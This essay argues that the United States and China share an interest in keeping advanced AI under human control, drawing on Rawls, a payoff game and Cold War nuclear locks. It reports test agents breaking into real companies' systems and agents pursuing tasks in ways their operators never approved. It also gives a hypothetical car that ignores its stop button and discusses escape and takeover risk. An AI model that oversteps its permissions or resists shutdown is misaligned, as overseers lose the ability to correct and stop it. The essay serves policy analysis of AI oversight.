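# Human control of advanced AI as a shared interest of the United States and China

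## Human control of AI and the two states that lead its development

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI). Their governments disagree about individual rights, political power and how a society should be run, and they compete over the technology. Yet leaders of both countries now say that humans must stay in control of AI, and Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject at their 2026 summits.

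### What control means

*Human control* of an AI system means that people can direct, correct and stop it, and that it stays within the limits they set. *Controllability* is the property of the system that makes this possible, whatever the controllers' purposes. *Oversight* covers the people, tests and monitoring that reveal a system's behaviour and allow someone to correct it.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer effectively oversee, correct or stop a system. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe the risk similarly, as AI becoming too autonomous and capable for humans to reliably oversee and correct. A glossary from Tsinghua University in Beijing supplies a Chinese definition. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, predicts that people will lose control gradually, as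 AI models gain influence over economic and social decisions. It grades severity by levels. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work, the harm is large and few ways of containing it remain.

*Value alignment* is a separate matter. It means making an AI system act on particular values, which raises the question of whose.

A self-driving car shows the difference between control and good purpose. Suppose a car obeys its owner's every order, including orders to stop, and the owner uses it to flee a bank robbery. The car is perfectly controllable but serves a bad end. Now suppose engineers design another car to protect its passenger's health above everything else. It detects an irregular heartbeat, speeds to the hospital, and ignores the stop button because stopping would delay treatment. Its purpose is kind, but the passenger has lost control of the car.

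### Three dangers

Talks about AI safety often mix dangers that call for different remedies.

An AI system might escape everyone's control. The worry is greatest with *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent may pursue its assignment in ways that its operators never approved and do not notice in time. This happened on a small scale in 2026, when agents being tested broke into the computer systems of real companies.

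A criminal or terrorist might also misuse an AI system that works exactly as designed, for example by getting its help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The system is still under human control, but the wrong person controls it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by Computer Weekly, likewise treats malicious use separately from malfunctions and loss of control.

States also use AI against each other. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which hackers affiliated with China had an AI system do most of the work on its own. They targeted 30 organisations and got into several, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The two countries hack each other. When reporters asked Trump about Chinese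 cyberattacks in May 2026, he replied that "what they do, we do too."

How far the two governments' interests align depends on the danger. An AI that no one controls threatens both, and a terrorist with a capable model mostly does too. When one state uses AI against the other, the attacker gains what the victim loses, and better control makes the weapon more useful to its owner. An agreement on controllability would therefore leave much of the military and intelligence rivalry unchanged. These dangers can also overlap, since a hacker who releases an autonomous agent may lose control of it.

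### What AI agents can do in late 2026

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, mostly on software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and finds that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Agents can also work in large teams. In a company experiment described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to produce an operating system that boots on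 a laptop.

Agents do worse on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Naam makes the sharpest criticism of the long horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculating from company data that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. These figures differ from METR's partly because the success rate is stricter and partly because real work is messier. The company data look more impressive at a lower success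 rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Even the lower figures make control a practical question. Nobody can read everything that a thousand subagents write in eight days, so supervisors have to rely on tests, logs and other software to detect when something has gone wrong. Developers also increasingly use AI to build its successors. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most useful, and METR thought the true pace could be anywhere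 from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. OpenAI expects that keeping human oversight through a much larger acceleration will require solving new technical and governance problems.

### Who builds the models

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI also build models. In China dozens of companies compete, including the start-ups DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot AI. The internet giants Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu have their own model families, and even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model in June 2026. A rule for frontier developers would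 therefore bind a handful of firms in the United States and a much larger, less stable group in China.

The two industries also release their models differently. Leading American companies mostly keep their models on their own servers, where they can monitor use, change the model or switch it off. Chinese developers more often publish *open-weight models*. Anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training, and run or alter the model on their own machines. The developer cannot recall it afterwards. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking and other cyber skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, by the middle of 2027 companies and criminals alike will be able to download, for free, models with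 the cyber skills of today's closed models.

### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates put the American lead at four to nine months. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on subjects from mathematics to cybersecurity and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models, though DeepSeek had presented it as roughly their equal. CAISI also reported that the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that the agency probably has a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the gap has hardly changed. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July. In late November,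 Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a figure of up to nine months.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, gave a very different impression in October when it put the gap at only 3%. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, the figure comes from a test called LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. A difference in points on one test does not translate into months, and even a small one can take a long time to close, so the gap in months is probably the better guide.

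It is even less clear how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted the United States to get further ahead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer.

### Chips and copied answers

Much of the lead depends on *compute*, the amount of calculation that chips perform to train and run AI models. US *export controls* restrict China's access to the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, which leaves Chinese companies with less compute for training frontier models. The first major controls on AI chips, in October 2022, had a modest effect. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) attributes this to Chinese firms' stockpiles of chips and to new chips that Nvidia, the leading American supplier, designed to comply with the rules.

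American policy has also wavered. In December 2025 Trump signalled that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, which is less advanced than its best products. CSIS recounts that none had reportedly arrived by May 2026, this time because the Chinese Communist Party restricted purchases. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that export controls shut American firms out of a huge market and hasten China's self-sufficiency. Meituan trained its model entirely on Chinese chips, which lends his argument some support.

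A developer short of compute can use *distillation*, which means sending large numbers of questions to a strong model and training its own model on the answers. This costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. Companies routinely distill their own models, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models in this way.

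### Where the two states disagree

The US Constitution protects individual rights against the government, and courts can enforce them. Its guarantee of free speech leaves officials little power to decide what people or companies publish. China's leadership gives more weight to social stability and collective development, places the Communist Party's authority above other institutions, and regards guiding public information as part of governing. China's 2022 rules, for example, require the algorithms that recommend news and videos to promote "positive energy" and socialist values. An AI model that met Chinese expectations on political subjects would fail American ones, and vice versa. Agreeing to align AI with "human values" would therefore resolve little of the disagreement between the two governments.

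The two states also differ in how much power they have over business. Between 2020 and 2022, Chinese authorities halted the stock-market listing of the finance company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and, in some cases, had state entities take seats on company boards. American companies can more easily refuse their government and can challenge it in court. Neither system is entirely uniform, however. Singer and Sheehan describe how Chinese regulators softened a strict draft rule on generative AI in 2023 after scholars criticised it and Baidu and other companies lobbied against it, and the US government restricts which chips American companies may sell abroad.

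### The question and nine cases

Kelly and colleagues, two of whom are former US security officials, took the subject of loss of control to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. They acknowledged that the differences in values and systems are real, and argued that common cause on such risks "is not a concession." Whether they are right is an open question. Can two states with such different ideas of rights and power hold human control of AI as a common goal, and what would they actually do together to keep AI controllable and under oversight? Nine cases bear on the answer. The first is a precedent from the Cold War, and the others run roughly from those that ask least of the two governments to those that ask most:

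1. what the United States and the Soviet Union shared about controlling nuclear weapons;
2. the Tsinghua glossary, an attempt at common definitions;
3. the rules on controllability that each country makes for itself;
4. the red lines, behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have, drawn up by Chinese and Western scientists;
5. the understandings of 2024 and 2026 on human decisions over nuclear and military force;
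6. the Trump–Xi summits of 2026 and the official dialogue on AI;
7. a channel for warning each other of AI incidents;
8. the exchange of tests and safety research between rivals;
9. a limit on the pace of AI development that each side could verify.

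## Agreeing on control without agreeing on values

The American and Chinese governments each want the future to follow their own values, or at least not the other's. An AI system that no one controls would serve neither government, because it would pursue whatever goals it acquired in training and neither could correct it. Each therefore has a reason to prevent this, even if the two distrust each other completely. Each also has a reason to want the other's developers to keep control of their systems, since an escaped system could attack computers in any country.

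Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, makes this argument in Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. "People cooperate when interests are aligned," he said in Shanghai, and he expects that any country that found a way to stop AI from taking over would gladly share it. Sun (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua, reaches a similar conclusion in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, which lists loss of control among the risks that neither country can handle alone and suggests that the two think of themselves as "co-risk bearers".

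The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that an uncontrolled AI would serve neither side. Such an AI might happen to keep some of its makers' values, and then their country would lose less than the other. The damage might also fall on only one country. If a rogue agent crippled only American banks, some officials in Beijing might see it mainly as a rival's misfortune. The argument is strongest for failures large enough to harm both countries.

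### The same rule for different reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls studied a similar problem inside a single country. Citizens of a democracy disagree permanently about religion and morality, and a government could make them all accept one doctrine only by oppressing them. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how such a society could still be stable. He argued that opposing doctrines can support the same political principles, each from its own premises, and called this agreement an *overlapping consensus*. For example, a religious believer may favour toleration because they believe faith has to be free, while a follower of Kant or Mill may favour it because of an ideal of individual liberty.

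The idea also applies to AI. An American official might want people to stay in control because citizens have a right to govern themselves, while a Chinese official might want it because the Party is responsible for social order. Both could support a rule that people must be able to stop any AI agent.

Rawls would have called such an agreement a *modus vivendi*, which he ranks below an overlapping consensus. His typical example of a *modus vivendi* is a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it is against its interests, and each may pursue its goals at the other's expense once conditions change. An overlapping consensus rests on moral grounds, so people go on supporting it even when their own side becomes dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century had no such consensus. Both faiths then held that a ruler should suppress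 heresy, so any toleration between them would have ended as soon as one side became dominant.

A US–Chinese agreement would pass the test only in part. If one country gained an overwhelming lead in AI, it would still want to control its own systems, which would probably endanger it first. But it would have much less reason to keep accepting inspections or limits it had agreed to as an equal. The interest in control is therefore more durable than any agreement based on it.

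Rawls thought a modus vivendi could grow into something better. After the Reformation, people accepted toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil war, and later came to value it. He thought this was possible because most people's moral views are loose enough to adjust, and because trust grows when shared arrangements work for a long time. But he expected the change to take generations, and AI is changing within months.

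In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) describes a less demanding kind of agreement. He observes that people in legal disputes often agree on an outcome, and on a fairly narrow explanation of it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For instance, judges with opposing theories of punishment can agree that a certain sentence is too long.

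People can also agree on an abstraction and leave its meaning open. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples, and considers such abstractions crucial to making constitutions. The statement that humans must stay in control of AI is another example. It is useful for starting talks, but officials could sign it while meaning very different things by it. A rule that developers must disconnect dangerous agents from the internet during tests is much more specific, and the two governments could accept it without discussing democracy.

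Iason Gabriel, a philosopher who works on AI ethics, was among those who brought Rawls's idea to the field. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he argues that the task is to find principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can all accept, since even someone who had found the true morality could not persuade everyone else. But he concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be premature, because shared words can be mere "placeholders" that hide a dispute. He cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but disagreed about what the principles meant and how to apply them.

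Gabriel is somewhat more hopeful about control. He uses another of Rawls's ideas, the *veil of ignorance*, which asks what rules people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or their place in society. They would probably want AI to be safe. Gabriel adds, more tentatively, that they might want opportunities for human control, both for safety and because they would value their freedom to direct their own lives. A government that cares only about its own power could accept the safety reason without accepting the one about freedom.

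*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) argues that misunderstandings cause more of the mistrust between China and the West than people suppose, and that practical agreement is possible even where real differences remain. One of its examples is the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which is a poor precedent for two great powers because no state that has nuclear weapons has joined it. Its suggestion to begin with outcomes that everyone wants to avoid is more promising, since people in every culture value safety.

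Critics of this approach say that norms justified in several ways become too thin to mean anything or too fragile to last. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is more robust when several moral traditions support it, provided that each has substantial reasons of its own. That reply applies to human control of AI only if both governments have such reasons.

Rawls also argues that an agreement on principles is worthless unless the parties agree on how to assess evidence and decide whether anyone is breaking the principles. If Washington and Beijing both promise to keep AI under human control, they will still need a shared way to tell whether an AI system is under control.

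### What each government has to lose

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal Washington think tank, argues that Beijing has a self-interested reason to want American AI under control. In the paper's account, the Chinese Communist Party's core interest is to keep its power and legitimacy, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten both. The Party probably believes that its own companies are under control, so it would see the greatest danger in an American company that rushes out a new model under pressure from competitors and investors.

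This is an inference about what Chinese leaders think, and some of the evidence for it concerns a different fear. A December 2025 Wall Street Journal report, excerpted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, describes leaders who worry that chatbots could lead people to question the Party. New rules therefore require companies to filter political content out of training data and give chatbots an ideological test before release. A government can worry about what chatbots say without worrying that AI agents will escape. In *Technological trade-offs*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says it is hard to know whether the elite fears the technology itself or growing public anxiety about it. In one Chinese survey, the share of workers who worried that AI might replace them rose from 49% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

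The most powerful forms of AI also seem not to have been a priority for the Party until recently. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports a Chinese expert's view that the prospect of AI with general human abilities interested some people in China but did not drive Party policy. Xi has since become more specific. Early in 2026 he raised a possible technical loss of control over frontier AI, and at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, he called for AI to be "always under human control". The regime-survival reading is therefore plausible, but speeches cannot show how much the Party would give up to reduce the risk.

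American motives are mixed as well. Trump's stated aims for AI include security and dominance, and American companies want to sell their products before a competitor does. Kulacki argues that the industry's leaders supported Trump because he promised them free rein, which gives the government a political reason to avoid restrictions. But elected officials would take the blame for a disaster, and the armed forces don't want weapons that ignore orders.

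Some observers think a deal is easier with an American government that cares less about spreading a liberal order, because it has fewer quarrels with Beijing to settle before it can discuss AI. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) notes that Trump's first-term agreements relied more on shared interests than on shared values. It also cites his remark that AI could become "the rabbit that gets away" as a sign that he understands the danger.

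### A game with invented numbers

A shared interest in avoiding disaster does not guarantee that either side will act on it. A simple game shows when it would. Suppose each government can either race for the lead in AI or restrain itself by going no faster than it can while keeping control. Each values its own lead at 10, the rival's lead at −5, a balanced outcome at 4 and loss of control at −100. The numbers are invented and the same for both sides.

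If only one side races, it takes the lead. If both race, each leads half the time, so the average value is 2.5 while control holds. If neither races, the outcome is balanced. The rival's lead is worth so much less than one's own mainly because the two governments disagree about values. Both governments lose 100 if control is lost, whichever country's laboratory causes it.

Racing also makes loss of control more likely. If the risk is low, at 2% when both race, 1% when one races and 0.2% when neither does, a government's expected value when both race is 0.98 × 2.5 − 0.02 × 100, or 0.45. The table gives one government's expected value in every case, for these risks and two higher sets. Each set lists the risk when both race, then when one races, then when neither does.

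| Risk of losing control | Both race | It races, rival restrains | It restrains, rival races | Neither races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 2%, 1%, 0.2% | 0.45 | 8.90 | −5.95 | 3.79 |
| Medium: 12%, 8%, 1% | −9.80 | 1.20 | −12.60 | 2.96 |
| High: 20%, 10%, 2% | −18.00 | −1.00 | −14.50 | 1.92 |

At low risk, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival restrains itself, racing brings 8.90 and restraint 3.79. If the rival races, racing brings 0.45 and restraint −5.95. Both governments therefore race and end up with 0.45 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3.79. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. An agreement would benefit both, but each would gain by cheating, so the agreement would have to penalize cheating.

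At medium risk, each government does best by doing what the other does. If its rival shows restraint, restraint brings a payoff of 2.96, compared with 1.20 for racing. If its rival races, racing brings −9.80, compared with −12.60 for restraint. This is called a *stag hunt*, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but are tempted to chase hares alone. Neither government wants to cheat if it believes the other will keep its word, so reassurance matters more than punishment.

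When the risk is high, a government is better off slowing down no matter what its rival does. Even if the rival raced ahead, joining in would raise the risk from 10% to 20%.

Only the perceived risk changes between the rows of the table. Each government wants the lead, and dislikes the other's lead, just as much in every row. A higher perceived risk is enough to make both governments unwilling to enter a race that neither could otherwise quit without ending up worse off. With these payoffs, a government facing a restrained rival stops wanting to race once racing adds more than about five percentage points of risk.

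The result also depends on scoring loss of control at −100. Someone who equates it with human extinction might score it at −1,000, which would make restraint the better choice even at the low risks.

The result depends on what the governments believe, and experts disagree widely about the risk. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20%, while others consider such a disaster fanciful. If Beijing believed the high estimates and Washington the low ones, China would restrain itself and the United States would race. Each side therefore has a motive to exaggerate the danger when talking to the other, which makes evidence that the other side can check for itself more valuable than warnings. Chinese state television seemed to have this motive in mind before the talks of September 2026, when it asked Washington to distinguish a "genuine security threat"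 from technological competition.

In the game, a government that fully understands the danger will still race at medium risk if it expects its rival to race. The Center for American Progress's claim that the two sides need not trust each other, and need only understand how severe the risks are, therefore holds at high risk but not at medium risk.

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed a halt in AI development, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His reasoning is consistent with either a stag hunt, in which a credible Chinese commitment to pause would change the American choice, or a prisoner's dilemma, in which Washington would race anyway and Chinese behaviour is only an excuse.

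Real governments face harder choices than this. They can restrain themselves a little or a lot, they can revise their decisions, and they have to get their own companies to comply. A government may sincerely promise restraint and still fail to deliver it.

### When defeat looks worse than the risk

The −5 reflects a government's values because it measures how much that government would hate to lose. It affects the government's choice only if the rival might race. If the rival is certain to restrain itself, the government is choosing between its own lead and a balanced outcome, so its aversion to losing makes no difference.

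The value a government places on its rival's lead matters a great deal when the rival may race. At high risk, if that value is below −12, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which restraint is the better choice only if the rival also restrains itself. At −20, for example, a government whose rival races gets −24 by racing and −28 by restraining itself.

At medium risk, each government will restrain itself only if it is confident enough that the other will too, and greater hostility raises the confidence it needs. If it values the rival's victory at −5, the original figure, it restrains itself when it thinks the rival is at least 61% likely to do the same. At −20, it has to be 85% sure. At −100, which makes the rival's victory as bad as losing control altogether, it has to be more than 96% sure. Close allies who hardly minded each other's lead would need no assurance. Two states that disagree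 about values can therefore still agree on control, but the more they fear each other's victory, the better they must be able to verify each other's restraint.

Some critics doubt that any assurance would be good enough, because a state may accept a serious risk of losing control of AI rather than let a rival win. The Party's concern for its own survival gives it reason to fear American AI as well as rogue AI. Brundage and Werner warn that if Beijing came to see American leadership in AI as a threat to Party rule, it might cut corners on safety or even go to war, though in April 2025 they did not think things had gone that far. People in Washington who expect a Chinese lead to end American freedom can reason the same way.

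Brundage and Werner propose that the United States make clear that it does not intend to use AI to undermine the Party's authority. This reassurance would give Chinese leaders more room to be careful. In the game, it would raise the payoff of −20 or −100 back towards −5.

The advice is sensible but hard to follow. Many Americans would object to a promise that seems to protect one-party rule, and the Party has no good way to verify it. Even uncensored American chatbots, though not designed as weapons, could look like subversion to officials in Beijing. Reassurance would probably have to be narrow, such as a commitment not to attack the systems the other government uses to control its own AI.

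### Control by whom

Agreeing that humans should control AI does not settle which humans should control it. In the Australian Strategic Policy Institute report *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) object that Beijing and Western governments use the same vocabulary for different purposes. Chinese policy has required AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" since 2017, but the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also covers political security. Ryan and colleagues argue that the authorities want above all to keep the state safe.

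A 2025 Chinese standard requires companies to reject any source of training data if more than 5% of its material is "illegal or undesirable", a category that includes political content. Companies must also test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. A model that discussed the Communist Party's failures frankly could therefore fail a safety test. AI is already part of everyday repression in China, where police, courts and prisons use it and automated systems delete forbidden posts within seconds.

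The effects reach other countries that use Chinese models. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, describes a Ugandan chatbot built on an Alibaba model. The chatbot repeats Beijing's preferred accounts of China and also softens criticism of Uganda's government.

The objection applies beyond China. A president, a general or the head of an AI company could use obedient AI to seize power in any country. Plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some coups have failed because these people refused. AI agents that follow every order would remove that obstacle. Ryan and colleagues also criticise Western governments for biased predictive policing and wrongful automated debt collection, although they attribute most of these harms to neglect and China's to deliberate design.

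One reply is that uncontrollable AI would not free anyone. A dissident would gain nothing from a surveillance system that stopped obeying the government, because it would not obey the dissident either. China also built its censorship system long before any agreement on controlling AI, so such an agreement would not be its cause. Both governments also have an interest in stopping people who plot to seize power, since the Chinese Communist Party fears rivals and the US Constitution forbids such seizures.

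None of this protects people from their own government. Better methods for making AI obey can make repression more efficient, and an agreement that spread them without conditions would do some harm. How much depends on what the two sides share. A censor would gain little from a method for detecting that an agent has copied itself to another computer, but a lot from a method for making a model reliably refuse certain subjects, even if its inventors only wanted to keep models from explaining how to build bombs. Negotiators who take this objection seriously would concentrate on methods for containing, monitoring and stopping AI agents, and leave out methods for controlling the content of a model's answers. People would still need to defend rights through courts, legislatures and public protest, and an agreement on control would be no reason for the United States to stop criticising China's human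 rights record.

### Can training separate control from values?

The argument depends on engineers being able to make an AI controllable without deciding what it should value. Gabriel gives reasons to doubt this. To follow instructions, an AI has to understand what people mean by them, which requires some grasp of their culture and values. Some instructions, such as to do what is best for everyone, refer directly to values. A very fast system will also face situations in which nobody has time to give it orders, so it must act sensibly by default. Since people sometimes order harmful things, Gabriel thinks there may also be reasons to limit how far an AI obeys.

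Hinton agrees that governments share an interest in preventing an AI takeover, but his remedy relies more on the AI's values than on human control. According to GZERO Media (2025), he wants developers to give AI something like "maternal instincts", so that it truly cares about people, and thinks this may work better than trying to dominate a more intelligent system. Washington and Beijing might well disagree about how a caring AI should behave.

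Training can also give a model values that its next owner does not want. Wang cites a study of companies outside China that adapted a DeepSeek model and tried to remove its bias in favour of the Party. Some did not succeed. They could run the model and switch it off, but they could not fully correct it, so its built-in values limited their control over it.

The best reply is that an AI can understand a value without holding it, just as an interpreter can explain what both sides of a negotiation want without taking either side. An AI may need to know what a Chinese or an American user means by "fair", but the two governments do not have to agree on a definition to test whether it stops when told to. Each could train its models on its own values and still use the same tests of whether a model obeys a shutdown command, stays within its permissions and lets its operators change it. The DeepSeek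 case suggests that the last test may be the hardest to pass.

Control can never be fully separated from values, because controllability itself involves a value judgement. In the example of the self-driving car that ignores the stop button to get its passenger to hospital, a controllable car would have stopped, and the passenger might have died. Anyone who demands controllability accepts some losses of this kind because people cannot yet reliably tell when an AI's judgement should override theirs. American and Chinese officials could both accept that value judgement for as long as this doubt remains, without agreeing about free speech, elections or the role of the Party.

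## What the United States and the Soviet Union shared about controlling nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about property, religion, elections and the future of Europe, and each aimed thousands of nuclear weapons at the other. American officials still wanted the Soviet government to keep firm control of its nuclear weapons, because a missile launched by a Soviet officer without orders would have killed as many Americans as one launched on orders. Their case is the closest historical test of whether rivals with opposed values can cooperate on controlling a dangerous technology.

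### A lock inside the bomb

A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. A thief, or an officer acting alone, cannot set off the weapon without a code that higher authorities hold. *Who's Got Nukes, Part II* (2007) quotes The New York Times, which described the core of the system as a switch in the firing circuit. The user has to enter a number to start a timer for arming and detonation. Their forerunners were simple mechanical combination locks.

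Americans first wanted the locks for their own weapons. By the early 1960s the United States had spread nuclear weapons across Western Europe, and in a war Soviet troops might have overrun depots in West Germany within days. Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalled in Los Alamos Science's *Harold Agnew Speaks Out* that he helped develop the idea with President Kennedy. In the White House's now-declassified *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy decided to buy the locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces. The military had long resisted the locks because it feared losing its independence and worried that a faulty one might disable a warhead in a crisis.

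A PAL would not have made a Soviet bomb more destructive, but it would have reduced the number of people who could set it off, so the idea was safe to share. The locks did have some military value, though, because better control made the weapons easier to use. With locks, the United States could spread its weapons more widely across Europe, where the Soviet Union would have found them harder to destroy or capture in a single attack.

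### What Washington told Moscow

In December 1962, six months after Kennedy's order, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the new locks in a public speech on arms control at the University of Michigan. The administration meant the Soviet government to notice. Readers could learn that the locks existed, what they were for and that the Americans thought them worth having, but the circuit designs and codes stayed secret. The Times reported that Washington has shared ideas about such safeguards with other countries, but not the technologies.

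There is little public record of later contacts. The United States reportedly offered the Soviet Union help with the technology in 1971, and Soviet engineers developed a similar system. That September the two governments signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, "as it deems necessary", but neither gained the right to inspect the other's locks.

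The effect of the American hints is unclear. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want central control of the bombs, including their distrust of independent-minded officers. If they would have built the locks anyway, the episode is better evidence that the United States was willing to help a rival than that its help worked.

The sharing also required very little trust. Every lock on a Soviet weapon made Americans safer, even if Moscow gave nothing in return, so neither side had a reason to cheat. A mutual limit on AI development would not have this advantage.

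### China asks for the same help

In the early 1980s Agnew, by then a private citizen, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that his hosts asked for help with permissive action links (PALs), and Agnew took the request to Washington. Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

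The legal argument looks weak. The treaty bars nuclear powers from handing over weapons to anyone and from helping states without nuclear weapons to acquire them, but China counted as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition because it had tested its first bomb in 1964. American secrecy law was probably a more serious obstacle, because explaining how a lock works can require revealing how the warhead around it works.

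China asked for the locks again in the 1990s. *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (Coll, 2001) describes Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos scientist and intelligence analyst who made nine trips to China between 1990 and 1999. "Every trip, they asked for that," Stillman said of the locks. His hosts explained that splits in the army during the Tiananmen crisis of 1989 had shown them how dangerous it would be to lose control of a weapon. They asked for older American technology, which they said would make Chinese bombs safer without making American ones less secure.

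Kurt Campbell, a Pentagon official under President Clinton, remembered "a big debate" in Washington and believed the Chinese interest was sincere, but the United States refused. In a New York Times article reposted on LANL: The Rest of the Story (2007), David Sanger and William Broad attributed the refusal to a fear of teaching China too much about American weapons. Coll reports that China had turned to Russia for the locks by the mid-1990s. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, says only that he and his colleagues thought in 1994 that Russia might already have helped.

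The different answers are largely explained by the fact that the Americans had told the Soviet Union about an idea, whereas China already knew the idea and wanted the technology. China did have a real need. Hecker and his colleagues concluded that it relied on guards and procedures to keep its weapons safe, and had apparently not designed them to be *one-point safe*. A weapon is one-point safe if an accidental explosion at a single point in its conventional explosive does not cause a significant nuclear blast. But correcting that flaw involves the design of the warhead itself.

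China's nuclear tests show how closely safety and power can be connected. In October 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker's delegation that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. That same week China carried out a test that, according to a history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, helped it develop warheads small enough for several to fit on one missile. A test in July 1996 did demonstrate a safety improvement, an explosive that is less likely to go off by accident. An American adviser would have had trouble helping China make its warheads safer without also helping it make them smaller.

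The United States gave Pakistan the same answer after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) reports that the Bush administration considered sharing PALs but decided that it legally could not, despite earlier American help to France and Russia. The Pakistanis, for their part, suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn off their weapons. A government that accepts a rival's safety device has to trust whoever made it, which is a good reason to share the principle instead and let the government's own engineers build the device.

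People still disagree about whether the United States was wrong to refuse China the locks. Stillman thought the world would have been safer if China had received them. Gary Schmitt, a former White House intelligence analyst, told Coll that scientific exchanges inevitably reveal American secrets and that scientists fool themselves about what they are giving away. No unauthorised Chinese launch followed, but such events are so rare that this is weak evidence about who was right.

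### Guarding nuclear material after 1991

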